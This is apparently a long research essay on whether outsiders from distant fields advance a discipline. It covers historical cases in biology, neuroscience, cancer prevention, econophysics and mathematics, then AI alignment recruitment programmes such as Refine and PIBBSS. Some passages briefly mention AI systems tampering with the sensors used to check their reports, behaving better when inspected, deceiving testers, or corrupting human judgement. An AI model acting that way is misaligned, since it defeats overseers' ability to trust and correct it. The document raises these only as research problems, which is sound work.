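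Weaver thought that outsiders were doing the most promising work in biochemistry, and few of his grants in that area went to conventional biochemists. Kohler believes this changed the discipline, because a new generation of biochemists could use the new techniques and also understood physiology. But in 1936 Weaver himself admitted that much of the money had bought more research without changing its nature, and that the deeper effects were still mostly potential.

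He named the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch as one of the people whose work best showed those deeper effects. She proposed that proteins fold into cages held together by an unusual chemical bond. The geometry was elegant, but proteins don't have this structure. Weaver's division also supported research on rays that dividing cells supposedly gave off, but other laboratories failed to confirm the findings. Popular accounts of the programme seldom mention either line of work.

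Weaver also concentrated on biochemistry, genetics and cell physiology, which already had clear problems, good laboratories and a supply of recruits. He declined to build up biophysics as a separate field, partly because able young physicists hesitated to enter a profession with so few permanent jobs. So his programme mostly shows what outsiders can do when they join strong existing fields.

Historians disagree about how much the programme mattered. In 1982 Pnina Abir-Am attacked the standard view that Rockefeller money was central to the rise of molecular biology. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) sets out her argument. She described the programme as physics colonising biology, moving techniques across in the hope of rapid progress. It sped up the study of life at the molecular level, but in her view it did not create the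 discipline that took shape in the 1960s, by which time governments had become far more important as funders. Four other historians each published a reply.

García Deister adds an example that favours Abir-Am. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod, at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, explained how bacteria switch genes on and off. Jacob had been studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while Monod, on another floor, studied how bacteria adjust the enzymes they make. They gradually realised that one mechanism might explain both sets of results. Techniques from physics helped, and the Rockefeller Foundation supplied equipment, but nobody had set them the problem, which arose from their research in biology.

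Kohler and Abir-Am disagree less about what matters for recruitment than their dispute suggests. Both accept that physical scientists' techniques changed biology, and Kohler's evidence is mainly about biochemistry in the 1930s, while Abir-Am's criticism is mainly about a discipline that emerged thirty years later. The programme is therefore decent evidence that methods transfer between distant fields, but much weaker evidence that recruiting outsiders caused the later breakthroughs or that outsiders knew which questions to ask.

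### Two physicists who became biologists

Max Delbrück and Francis Crick contributed more to biology than a technique. Delbrück, a theoretical physicist from Berlin, went to the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1937 on a Rockefeller fellowship. There Emory Ellis, a biochemist already studying phages (viruses that infect bacteria), taught him to work with them.

Max Delbrück's best-known experiment, with Salvador Luria in 1943, shows what a physicist could add to biology. When phages attack a culture of bacteria, nearly all the bacteria die, but a few survive. Contact with the phage might make a small fraction of them resistant, or random mutations might have made some resistant earlier, as the culture grew. In the first case, the number of survivors should vary little between similar cultures, with a variance about equal to the mean. In the second, an early mutation would leave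 many resistant descendants, so a few cultures should have far more survivors than the rest.

Luria, who had trained in medicine, grew the cultures, and Delbrück worked out the mathematics. One set of twenty cultures averaged about 11 survivors each, but eleven had none and one had 107. If contact with the phage had caused the resistance, even one culture with no survivors would have been very unlikely, so the mutations had occurred before the contact.

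Delbrück's judgement about what to study was mixed. He hoped that biology would reveal new laws of physics, and it never did, but phages were an excellent choice of organism because they are simple and an experiment takes about a day. From 1945 he and his colleagues taught phage methods in a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, so later arrivals could learn in weeks what had taken him much longer.

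Crick had a degree in physics and had spent the war designing naval mines. He took up biology in 1947, spent two years in a laboratory that studied living cells, and then joined a Cambridge group that used X-rays to work out the structure of proteins. In 1951 he met James Watson, a biologist and former student of Luria's. Their first model of DNA, built that year, had three strands. Rosalind Franklin, who was taking X-ray pictures of DNA in London, came to see it and quickly pointed out that it was wrong because it left no room for the water that DNA holds. They built the correct model in 1953, relying on her data.

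Crick therefore needed about six years, a biologist as his partner, and a specialist who could tell him when he was wrong. After two years, his work in biology would have given an assessor little reason to hire him. But most physicists with an equally thin record at that stage did not discover anything comparable.

### Paying people while they learn

In the early 1990s neuroscience had many experimenters and few theorists. To change this, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation in 1994 gave $7 million over three years to centres at five American institutions. Most of the money paid for postdoctoral researchers trained in physics, mathematics, engineering or computer science to work in experimental brain laboratories. The Transmitter's *Long-standing theoretical neuroscience fellowship program loses financial support* reports that the Swartz Foundation later took over the programme, added centres at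 six more institutions, and is now closing it after more than thirty years.

The fellows' independent funding gave them time to learn biology. A laboratory head who pays a researcher from an ordinary grant needs someone productive right away, but a fellow with her own money costs the laboratory little while she catches up. Abbott and Marder (2022), in *Remembering Hirsh Cohen and His Role in Developing Computational Neuroscience*, add that Cohen, the Sloan officer in charge, insisted that experimentalists lead the centres because he wanted the theorists to become part of neuroscience rather than form a separate group.

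Abbott and Marder write that the Sloan initiative brought over 100 postdocs into neuroscience and that many became world leaders. Brandeis University's *Distinguished Alumni of the Swartz Center at Brandeis* lists former trainees who now hold faculty posts. The field itself grew. According to *Computational neuroscience*, a survey of the subject, Columbia, New York University and Stanford have each recruited five or six theorists, whereas a top university once had only one.

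This is encouraging, but it's impossible to say how much of the growth the fellowships caused. Marder directed one of the centres, and a list of successful alumni leaves out everyone who gave up. Some of the fellows would probably have found another way in. Abbott, a former particle physicist, moved into neuroscience before the centres existed. *Of the Helmholtz Club, South-Californian seedbed for visual and cognitive neuroscience* recounts that Caltech started a joint graduate programme in biology, engineering and physics in 1986, eight years before Sloan's money arrived.

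The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a private foundation that supports biomedical science, kept better records of a similar effort. Between 1996 and 2000 it chose ten university programmes that would teach biology to graduate students and postdocs with backgrounds in the physical sciences, mathematics or engineering. Each programme had one director from biology and one from another science. The fund encouraged trainees to have a mentor from each side, and the directors later said this was an important reason the programmes succeeded.

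Sung, Sankaran and colleagues followed up the trainees in 2007 and report in *Early Career Outcomes* that 82 percent of those in permanent jobs worked in academia, most of them in tenured or tenure-track posts. Those who had done postdoctoral work had spent an average of about three years on it. An outside biologist classified the recent papers of 70 of the academics, mainly by title and journal, and judged that 71 percent combined biology with another science.

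The 82 percent figure represents 75 out of 92 people, but 391 had taken part, and 152 of those who replied had doctorates. The 75 with academic posts make up 49 percent of those 152, though many of the others were probably still training. Sung and colleagues note that 59 percent of trainees in a federal biomedical programme held academic positions four years after their doctorates, but those trainees came from a different background and an earlier period. Sung and colleagues rightly call their own results a baseline. The results do ease a worry people had at the time, that those who trained between two fields would find jobs in neither.

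### A fellowship with a comparison group

The US National Cancer Institute's Cancer Prevention Fellowship comes much closer to measuring what a programme adds. It admits 10 to 15 postdocs a year from subjects such as biology, medicine and the social sciences, and supports them for up to four years. Fellows without a suitable degree spend the first year on a master's in public health, then do research under a mentor.

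Faupel-Badger, Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Independent Association of Postdoctoral Training with Subsequent Careers in Cancer Prevention*, surveyed former fellows of a postdoctoral programme in cancer prevention and applicants whom the programme had interviewed but rejected. Of the 119 former fellows, 52.1 percent spent most of their working time on cancer prevention, compared with 15.3 percent of the 85 rejected applicants.

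The alumni figure alone doesn't show the fellowship's effect, because people who apply for a fellowship in cancer prevention are already interested in it, and some would have worked in the field anyway. The rejected applicants give an idea of how many. They wanted the same training, were strong enough to reach an interview, and all completed postdoctoral work elsewhere. If the alumni would otherwise have had similar careers, the fellowship kept about 37 more of every 100 people working mainly on cancer prevention.

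Among alumni, 52.1 percent worked mainly in the field, compared with 15.3 percent of applicants, so the alumni's odds of doing so were about six times as high. The two groups also differed in age, discipline and other ways. After adjusting for the recorded differences, Faupel-Badger and colleagues estimated the odds ratio at 5.0, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.9 to 13.

Statistical adjustment cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. The selection committee presumably preferred finalists who seemed committed to cancer prevention, and committed people are more likely to stay in the field whether or not they win a fellowship. Among those who had left the field, 58 percent of applicants said their interests had changed, compared with 14 percent of alumni. Rejection may have changed the applicants' interests, or they may have been less committed from the start. Alumni may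 also use a broader definition of "cancer prevention" after years in a programme of that name.

*Outcomes of the NCI cancer prevention fellowship program* (Sherrer, Faupel-Badger and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap in a second survey, from 2024.

| | Alumni | Interviewed applicants who did not join |
|---|---|---|
| Most of their time on cancer prevention, 2014 survey | 52.1% | 15.3% |
| Most of their time on cancer prevention, 2024 survey | 49.2% | 30.6% |
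| Response rate, 2014 survey | 59% | 43% |
| Response rate, 2024 survey | 72% | 16% |

The change is mostly among the applicants, and it may be due to who replied to the survey. Only 52 of the 320 people it could reach replied, and those who had stayed in the field had more reason to. Some of the 52 had also turned the fellowship down.

In the second survey, Sherrer and colleagues found that, compared with applicants outside epidemiology, alumni outside epidemiology had 6 times the odds of working mainly on cancer prevention, alumni in epidemiology about 9 times, and applicants in epidemiology 11 times. So the fellowship seemed to make a large difference to people from other disciplines and none to epidemiologists, who were already close to the field, as one would expect if retraining helps distant researchers most. But the comparison relies on 37 applicants, the 95 percent interval for the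 sixfold figure runs from 1.2 to 30, and the fellowship may have turned some biologists into epidemiologists.

These figures all measure whether people stayed in the field, not how good their work was. A programme with more strong finalists than places could learn more by choosing the last few fellows by lottery, then having specialists judge the later work of winners and losers without knowing who had won.

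### Physicists in economics

In the 1990s many physicists began applying statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with huge numbers of particles, to share prices and incomes. The physicist Eugene Stanley named the field "econophysics" in 1995. These physicists took up economics without a foundation having to persuade them, and most stayed in physics departments and published in physics journals.

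In *Worrying trends in econophysics* (2006), Mauro Gallegati, Steve Keen, Thomas Lux and Paul Ormerod complained that econophysicists often didn't know what economists had already found, used weak statistics, expected to find universal laws where there might be none, and built models that left out basic features of an economy. These critics were economists, but they were unhappy with mainstream theory and sympathetic to the physicists, so it's hard to dismiss their complaints as a defense of their own field.

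Their complaint about models is easiest to see in one that treats people like molecules in a gas. Two people meet at random, one pays the other a random sum, and the total amount of money never changes. After many meetings, the share of people who have an amount *m* is proportional to

e^(−*m*/*T*),

where *T* is the average amount per person. Physicists had known this formula for over a century, with energy in place of money. Gallegati and colleagues objected that an economy also produces things, so total income isn't fixed in the way that the energy of a sealed gas is.

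The physicist Joseph McCauley replied the same year, accepting some of the criticism but disagreeing with part of the remedy. He thought the standard economic theory of markets in equilibrium had no support in the data, so physicists had little to gain from building on it. Victor Yakovenko, one of the physicists behind the gas model, later defended it in a review with the economist J. Barkley Rosser. They argued that money, unlike wealth, is conserved in trades between ordinary people, who can pass it on but can't create it.

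Yakovenko and Rosser's answer works for money, but it doesn't justify models that claim to explain income or wealth in the same way. McCauley's answer gives newcomers a fair reason to distrust a field's theories, but it doesn't excuse weak statistics. Econophysicists often plotted data on logarithmic scales and took a roughly straight line as evidence of a power law, in which very large values are much more common than in a bell curve. In 2009 Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman showed that fitting such lines can give badly wrong answers, and offered better tests. Two of the three had trained in physics, so outsiders helped correct the mistake, but only after it had appeared in many papers.

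### When newcomers crowd a field

Recruiting good people can also displace people already in the field. After the Soviet Union collapsed, several hundred of its mathematicians moved to the United States. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found in 2012 that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with that of the newcomers published less after they arrived and wrote fewer outstanding papers. The émigrés' papers made up for this decline, but there was no evidence that they had greatly increased the total output of American mathematics.

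In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), Borjas and Doran found that the Americans moved away from the émigrés' subfields. They should have moved towards them if working near brilliant newcomers had mainly been a chance to learn. Competition seems to have mattered more than that chance, probably because the number of university posts and journal pages grew slowly.

These émigrés were already experts in the subfields they joined, so the studies provide little evidence about how far skill transfers. The Americans changed subject, but only within mathematics and because others had crowded them out. The lesson for recruiters is to subtract any work a newcomer displaces when estimating what that person adds. The loss should be smaller in a fast-growing field, unless new arrivals all depend on the same few senior people.

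### What differed between the cases

The physicists who did well in biology and neuroscience usually had years to learn, worked beside biologists, and could learn from experiments when they were wrong. Econophysicists could start publishing almost immediately, often for other physicists. They had plenty of data, but nobody can rerun a stock market with one thing changed. Because these conditions occurred together, the cases can't show which mattered most.

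Wrinch and Crick both proposed structures for large biological molecules, and both were wrong at first. Franklin corrected Crick almost immediately, and he tried again while working alongside a colleague and a group of X-ray specialists. Wrinch's theory lasted about three years before chemists, including Linus Pauling, made a strong case that the cage-like structures she proposed would be unstable, and she kept defending it afterward. Temperament may explain part of the difference, but it probably helped Crick that he worked every day with people who knew the subject.

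The cases are less clear about how much of a field's literature newcomers should learn. Kohler thinks Weaver was a better promoter of biology because he had never learned to divide it into the usual disciplines. Marder told The Transmitter that she wanted people with a physicist's mathematical tools and a good biologist's intuition. Both could be right, since Weaver chose projects for others to carry out, while Marder's fellows had to build models that fitted real neurons. A newcomer can reasonably doubt a field's theories, as McCauley did, but still needs to know its facts and which ideas people have already tried.

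That takes time. Crick needed about six years, the Burroughs Wellcome trainees who did postdoctoral work spent about three years on it, and the cancer fellowship lasts up to four. Alignment fellowships usually last months, which may be long enough for someone whose methods already suit the work. But a programme that hopes to help a physicist become someone like Delbrück or Crick would probably have to support her for several years, with no guarantee of success.

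## Whether a young field with weak feedback favours outsiders

Physicists who moved into biology joined a field with a large literature and experiments that could show them when they were wrong. Alignment has less of both, and some of its researchers think this makes it an exception to the usual advantage of insiders. They argue that alignment is pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers haven't agreed on its problems, methods and standards of success. Newcomers therefore have less to catch up on than they would in chemistry. Other fields also have tools that alignment lacks, and alignment researchers will recognise when an outsider uses one well.

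A programme that relies on this argument needs someone who can tell good contributions from bad ones. Otherwise, an outsider's best idea may go to waste, and the programme can't learn from its results which outsiders to admit next.

### Three cases for recruiting outsiders

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) compared most alignment researchers to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks they choose easy problems over ones that humanity's survival may depend on. For example, a newcomer might want an AI system to report honestly what it knows, then realise that it could tamper with the sensors people use to check its reports, so that nobody would notice a false one. She can't see where to begin, and within seconds she turns to an easier version of the problem.

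Wentworth has met people who do see where to begin, most notably physicists. He puts the necessary ability and knowledge at roughly the level of a "physics postdoc", though he doesn't mean the title is required, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. After trying to train people, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. When readers questioned the emphasis on physics, he explained that he cares less about physicists' raw intelligence than about how much applied mathematics they know. They notice when part of a new problem resembles something familiar, and use the tools that worked there.

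He blames the shortage of such people on recruitment through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. MATS disputed this in a reply, at least for its own fellowship, where undergraduates were only about 20 percent of recent participants.

Geoffrey Irving argues that people have tried too few approaches to alignment, a case that depends less on the quality of today's recruits. In *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, he asks for problems written in the language of other disciplines. He also defends simplified models, the "spherical cows" of physics, as long as somebody checks whether their insights hold in a real system. He would count some failures as progress too, because if outside experts found that alignment is fundamentally hard, governments and companies could consider that when deciding what to deploy.

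The organisers of AFFINE, a month-long seminar in spring 2026, think that the scarce skill is finding the right questions. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) invited highly skilled people from mathematics, philosophy, finance and other fields, and required no knowledge of AI safety. The organisers wanted participants to understand the problem well enough to attempt it later, and didn't expect promising research within the month. When they sought funding for a second seminar, they argued that the well-defined problems now available won't fill the gaps in the field's understanding, and that incentives discourage the slow, confusing work that might. They also expect AI systems to improve fastest at research with precise questions and results that can be checked quickly, which would leave the less defined research to people.

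Irving wants insiders to formulate problems for outsiders to solve, while AFFINE wants newcomers to formulate problems themselves. Irving's approach has better evidence. InnoCentive's prizewinners answered questions that companies had carefully prepared, and no experiment has shown that research taste carries over to a distant field.

### How settled the field is

The word "pre-paradigmatic" comes from the work of Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short explanation by the agent foundations group Dovetail, defines it as the lack of a generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. Complexity theory has such a set, so a researcher in that field can usually recognise the type of result in a new paper, such as a proof that no fast algorithm exists for some problem, and knows how it relates to others of that type. Alignment researchers often have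 to work out what a paper is meant to show before they can judge whether it succeeds.

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that the phrase "value alignment" has no agreed meaning, and cites Khlaaf's argument that this lack of cohesion has led to contradictory approaches. Prominent theorists have also published differing lists of the core problems.

But the field looks much more settled in its daily work. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), researchers increasingly treat alignment as a practical engineering problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* itself quotes a complaint that proposals from the AI safety community have converged on "a narrow set of technical solutions". Researchers can share methods without agreeing on what the methods are for. Interpretability researchers, for example, use many of the same techniques on the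 same models, and a newcomer has to learn those techniques whether or not the techniques will ever make a powerful system safe.

Wentworth accepts that a paradigm has partly formed, but thinks it formed around the wrong work. If he is right, outsiders would still be useful, but because insiders are mistaken rather than because there is little to learn. The claim that nothing is settled is plausible for conceptual work and much of the theory, but much less so for experiments on language models, where most alignment researchers work.

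### What newcomers still have to learn

Alignment has had only a few thousand person-years of work, so its literature is much shorter than what a century of chemistry has produced, and nobody in the field has a forty-year head start. There is some evidence that this helps outsiders. Papers tend to have less impact the further scientists move from their earlier work, but when scientists rushed into research on COVID-19, this pattern appeared in far fewer fields than it did for other papers that year.

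A short literature can still take a long time to absorb if the hard part is understanding why the obvious ideas fail. Wentworth made this point in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), two years before he called for physicists. He estimated that about 75 percent of newcomers from machine learning first propose some way of training an AI system to help align AI systems. Newcomers who prefer theory tend to reinvent methods in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. He guessed that most people need about five years to get from their first idea to something plausibly useful, roughly the time Crick needed in biology. He called these impressions tentative and his data very limited.

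Funders who hope to back many independent attempts will get fewer of them if newcomers share the same idea. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 percent chance of success, give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. But if 75 of the 100 newcomers have the same idea, and it works for all of them or for none, they count as one attempt. With the other 25, that makes 26 attempts, and the chance of at least one success falls to 1 − 0.99²⁶, or about 23 percent.

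One reader objected that the common ideas aren't bad, and that each is a research topic with its own open problems. This is true of debate, for example. But the calculation is the same whether the shared idea is good or bad, because the newcomers have added little variety either way.

But Wentworth's figure isn't evidence against distant researchers in particular, because the 75 percent came from machine learning and had adjacent experience. He noticed that philosophers seemed to get past their first ideas unusually fast, and he believed that his own five years on related problems had saved him three or four years. He also thought that a summer of mentoring at MATS had saved the typical participant about three years, mostly by making people look for holes in their own plans, though he was judging his own students. If a summer can do that much, slow learning is a weaker reason to turn outsiders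 away than his five-year figure suggests.

Other sceptics doubt that ability is what newcomers lack. A field-builder in France who had recruited people for their raw intellect, including International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, reported that those who lasted were the motivated ones who already knew the arguments about AI risk. Another critic of Wentworth thought that the work mainly requires a willingness to stay confused for years, as Einstein did before arriving at relativity. A third pointed out that this example is weak because nobody remembers the people who were just as obsessed and got nowhere.

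Wentworth and the field-builder may be describing different jobs. The field-builder's examples of useful work included public statements, safety commitments by companies and demonstrations of deceptive models, and few people need a physicist's mathematics for these. Wentworth wants progress on problems that he thinks almost nobody is working on. A group of motivated people who know the literature could do the field-builder's kind of work very well and make no progress on Wentworth's problems. But a programme can also teach people about the problem, whereas it has only a few months to teach them mathematics, so the field-builder's observation doesn't by itself rule out a motivated physicist.

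### Tools from other fields

Irving's talk gives several examples of methods from other fields. Computational mechanics, which grew out of physics, helps researchers describe the geometry of a language model's internal representations as it reads a sequence. Other researchers are adapting renormalisation, a technique from field theory for finding which details of a system matter at larger scales. Although companies try to automate human feedback, their researchers still check data and model outputs by eye, so the biases that psychologists study are still present.

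The need for methods from safety engineering may be even clearer. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI researchers try to show that a system can do something and report its average performance. Alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even in rare cases or when someone tries to provoke it. Aviation and nuclear engineers have faced this problem for decades. For commercial aircraft, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

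Navaie doesn't think alignment can adopt that number. Aircraft engineers have records of past failures and a good idea of how parts break, and an AI model, unlike a wing, might behave better because someone is inspecting it. So an aviation engineer who moves into alignment can bring a way of building an argument for safety, but can't use most of the statistics. Similarly, the general method of Schraagen's psychologists carried over to a new subject better than their practical knowledge did.

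In an online discussion of alignment, a senior scientist from another discipline made a broader case for such outsiders. The scientist argued that their background knowledge grows with experience, that more of it is correct the more rigorous their old field is, and that more of it is new to alignment the further apart the two fields are. Outsiders, the scientist added, also avoid some false beliefs that all the insiders share. The scientist admitted to a personal interest in the conclusion and accepted that most of what experts believe in a decently rigorous field is true.

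That is a good reason not to treat a new arrival as a beginner. But an outsider's knowledge can be rigorous and new without being useful. An expert's knowledge of how yeast forms spores, for example, may have no bearing on language models. Outsiders may also choose the part of a problem that suits their tools, even if the answer is more likely to lie elsewhere. Johannes Mayer, who has tried to teach alignment research, warned AFFINE that his students often escaped into linear algebra or more reading because it was clearer how to proceed there.

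Wentworth's evidence for physicists is thin too. He had in mind the kind of people he met at ILIAD, a theory conference whose participants mostly saw ways to tackle the hard problems. People who see no way to tackle them would be less likely to attend. He also claims that a doctorate in physics gives more general technical skill than one in almost any other technical subject, including machine learning. Lehman and colleagues found evidence that different doctorates teach different methods, but they didn't test physicists. A programme could test the claim cheaply by giving the same hard problem to physicists, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers who have never worked on alignment, and asking people who disagree with each other to judge the answers without knowing who wrote them.

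### Recognising a good contribution

Researchers can recognise success without agreeing on everything. Kuhn thought a paradigm wins followers by solving problems that people in the field already consider urgent. An outsider with a strange approach could therefore persuade rival camps by solving a problem they all care about, without first converting them to her way of thinking. For example, once mathematicians had shown how two strangers could communicate secretly without first sharing a key, people didn't need a theory of good cryptographic research to see that public-key cryptography was important.

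Wentworth is less optimistic, because most contributions fall far short of that. He imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to get a system to reveal what it knows, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and produces some small results, which encourage him and keep his funders paying. It is hard to measure whether those results make catastrophe less likely, but easy to see that they exist. Over many such cases, the field fills with people working on problems that yield visible results, whether or not those problems matter.

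This is a story rather than a measurement, and many people who work on debate would reject Wentworth's view of it. But the mechanism is plausible wherever funders can observe output more easily than value. It would reward outsiders who quickly apply a familiar tool to a minor question, and make those who spend two years learning what the real difficulty is look like failures.

Some evidence suggests that alignment researchers seldom check each other's work formally. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent, and one person did all the coding. A new paper can also hardly cite a replication of itself, so the absence of citations points less strongly to a lack of checking than it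 first appears. Nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some detail.

Wentworth's proposal relies on his own judgement that physicists make real progress on the hard parts of alignment, and other experienced researchers judge their work differently. If, as he argues with Alice and Bob, the field can't tell useful results from useless ones, funders have no obvious reason to trust his judgement over that of the people he criticises.

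### A separate community or a shared one

Wentworth wants the physicists to form a mostly separate community, because he thinks the existing one would teach them to value the wrong work. AFFINE's organisers had a similar worry, so they gave participants time to teach each other and told them not to aim for quick results. In a comment on AFFINE's proposal, Sandy Tanwisuth, who has worked with several organisations in the field, wrote that exploratory research needs a separate route from empirical research, because pressure for measurable results can leave work whose value appears only later without support.

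The senior scientist instead recommended pairing outsiders with alignment experts or putting them on expert teams. That is a large commitment, so organisers could first invite outsiders to a workshop. Both sides would learn whether a longer collaboration made sense, and at worst each invitation would waste one place for a few days.

The history of earlier fields mostly supports the scientist's view. The Sloan Foundation put physicists in laboratories led by experimentalists, and computational neuroscience became part of neuroscience. Econophysicists wrote largely for other physicists and repeated mistakes that economists or statisticians could have pointed out. Wentworth could reply that neuroscientists had reliable facts about neurons to teach, while alignment researchers would mostly teach their own bad habits. He could also cite Azoulay and colleagues, who found that outsiders took up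 a star scientist's questions more readily after the star died.

Much of this disagreement is about two kinds of independence, freedom to choose problems and freedom from criticism, which don't have to go together. A group of physicists can have its own money and several years to work on problems it chooses, and still send its drafts to people who think it is mistaken. Without that criticism, the physicists would soon become insiders themselves, with shared assumptions that nobody around them questions.

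### Breadth and the pace of a field

Whether a newcomer's wider background is an advantage may depend on how fast the field moves. Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019), in *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this using the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians had contributed more to some areas than to others, and their government had kept much of the work from foreigners. From about 1990 foreigners could read it, so areas such as integral equations suddenly sped up relative to the rest.

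The study followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union between 1980 and 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields before the collapse, while generalists had spread their papers more widely. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the shares of a person's papers in each subfield, her breadth is

1 − √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …).

Someone with all her papers in one subfield scores 0. Someone who splits her papers equally between two scores 1 − √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.29, which was just enough to count as a generalist.

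After the collapse, specialists' citation-weighted output in the slower areas fell by 22 percent relative to generalists'. Compared with that change, specialists in the faster areas did 83 percent better, which means they gained about 43 percent on the generalists there (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43). The pattern also held among mathematicians in Japan, where there is no record of Soviet mathematicians settling, so competition from immigrants doesn't explain it.

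These generalists had published in the areas concerned and also knew another area, so they were not outsiders. If dividing their time between two branches of mathematics was enough to make them fall behind in a fast-moving area, someone new to the whole subject would presumably have struggled more. In a slow area, a newcomer wouldn't necessarily share the generalists' advantage, because they knew both areas and she would know only her own.

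Teodoridis and colleagues also exclude scientific revolutions, in which a discovery undermines a field's foundations and specialists may lose their advantage. Critics of early alignment theory think something like this happened in the 2010s, when neural networks turned out to be unlike the idealised agents that theorists had been studying. Another such upheaval could help newcomers even in the fastest-moving part of alignment.

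### Experiments, proofs and open questions

The argument that a young field favours outsiders is weakest for experiments on language models, where feedback is fast. Researchers share many methods, new models keep changing what there is to know, and the results from mathematics suggest that specialists do best under these conditions. A researcher from a distant field is still a sensible choice if she has a method the team needs, such as designing studies with human judges, and works with people who know the models. Good general ability alone seems a poor reason to prefer her to someone with adjacent experience. However, the feedback is fast only about today's models. An experimenter can learn within a week whether an effect is real and still have no idea whether it will matter in a system that can deceive its testers. Outsiders with experience of rare failures or of deception may be undervalued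 in work on that question.

Outsiders have a much stronger case in the part of alignment where researchers can check a proof. A complexity theorist can start from a well-written problem with tools that took her ten years to master, and other mathematicians can tell whether she has solved it even if they have never heard of her. This part of alignment has also had few people and has moved slowly, which should favour breadth. That may change if AI systems, which are already very good at technical mathematics, produce large numbers of new results. Theorists will then be in much the same position as mathematicians after 1990, when those who knew one area deeply gained most. They will also spend less time proving things and more time deciding what to prove, which favours someone who understands both the mathematics and the AI systems. An outsider would therefore do well to find a partner in alignment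 early.

Conceptual work offers neither quick experiments nor proofs that settle the main question. This part of the field is unsettled, few people have a long head start, and a new way of describing the problem could be very valuable. But funders also have the most trouble recognising such a description here. They can't fairly judge a newcomer after six months, and even after several years they may have only the opinions of people who already disagreed. A funder could reasonably support a few exceptional outsiders for that long, and ask researchers from rival camps whether the work has changed what they would do next. It would have little basis for admitting many outsiders, since after ten years it might still not know whether they had helped.

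## What researchers from other fields have done in alignment so far

Since 2022, several programmes have brought people from other fields into alignment, and some of those people have worked on it long enough to have results. They have mostly done best when they applied a method they already knew to a question that someone in alignment had helped them choose. But the programmes were small and usually evaluated their own results, so they are a poor guide to how often people who switch into alignment succeed.

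### Refine and the search for new agendas

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran a three-month programme called Refine from August to October 2022. Its leader, Adam Shimi, wanted to produce conceptual researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued that newcomers usually learn from an established researcher and absorb that person's view of the problem. He also thought people exaggerated the entry requirements. He wrote that much good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics and philosophy, and that a newcomer needs only a few key ideas from the literature.

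Refine gave its five participants a generalist mentor, Shimi. The participants spent two weeks studying the history of science and how alignment researchers reason, then ten weeks proposing ideas, hearing objections and writing up the results.

In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its main aim. Two participants were pursuing their own projects, but these weren't radically different from established ones. A third was still working out a project, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted to learn more before starting. However, the group published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants understood the problem deeply. All five participants said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise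 have done.

He blamed recruitment for much of the failure. He had advertised on websites and in chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, overlapping communities interested in reasoning and AI risk, and the applicants were alike in many ways. A linguist or sociologist was unlikely to see the advertisements. He also came to think that participants should have started by criticizing ideas about alignment and surveying the state of the art, whereas he had earlier thought that newcomers needed little of the literature.

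The Refine programme barely tested outsiders, though it is often used as a cautionary tale about them. Of its five participants, two had already been deeply involved in alignment, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and only one was relatively new. Five people is also a very small sample. If each participant had a 30 percent chance of success, a group of five would still produce no successes about one time in six.

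Shimi gave his score early, a few weeks after the programme ended. One participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, later helped found Timaeus, which works on singular learning theory, and helped organise the ILIAD theory conference. Another, Tamsin Leake, founded Orthogonal in 2023 to work on a highly unorthodox way of specifying an AI system's goals in mathematics. A score given in 2024 might have been above zero, though it's hard to know how much credit Refine would deserve.

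Shimi did not run a second group. He had begun to doubt the aim of training people to invent new agendas, because such training still leaves them with the hard part of working out what would solve the problem.

### Three summers of the PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruited from much more distant fields. Its summer fellowship pairs researchers who study intelligent behaviour in nature or society with mentors from alignment. The 20 fellows in 2022 included about five philosophers, four neuroscientists or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems, three biologists and two economists. They attended a six-week reading group on AI risk, then spent twelve weeks on a project.

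PIBBSS judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows made interesting progress on promising research. Their subjects included how brains shape their own rewards and how easily a future AI system could corrupt a person's judgement. The organisers believed the fellowship had made a real difference to 12 fellows, many of whom had known little or nothing about alignment, and had led to three to five long-term collaborations. They were less happy with how little the fellows had written up by the end of the summer. They suspected academics were saving their ideas for a paper, when a forum post would have brought criticism sooner.

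About half of the projects dealt with theories of agency, complex systems or the nature of minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Another five tried to use ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology to understand current machine-learning systems. These were more uneven, and mentors were less excited by them. The ones that succeeded tended to come from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

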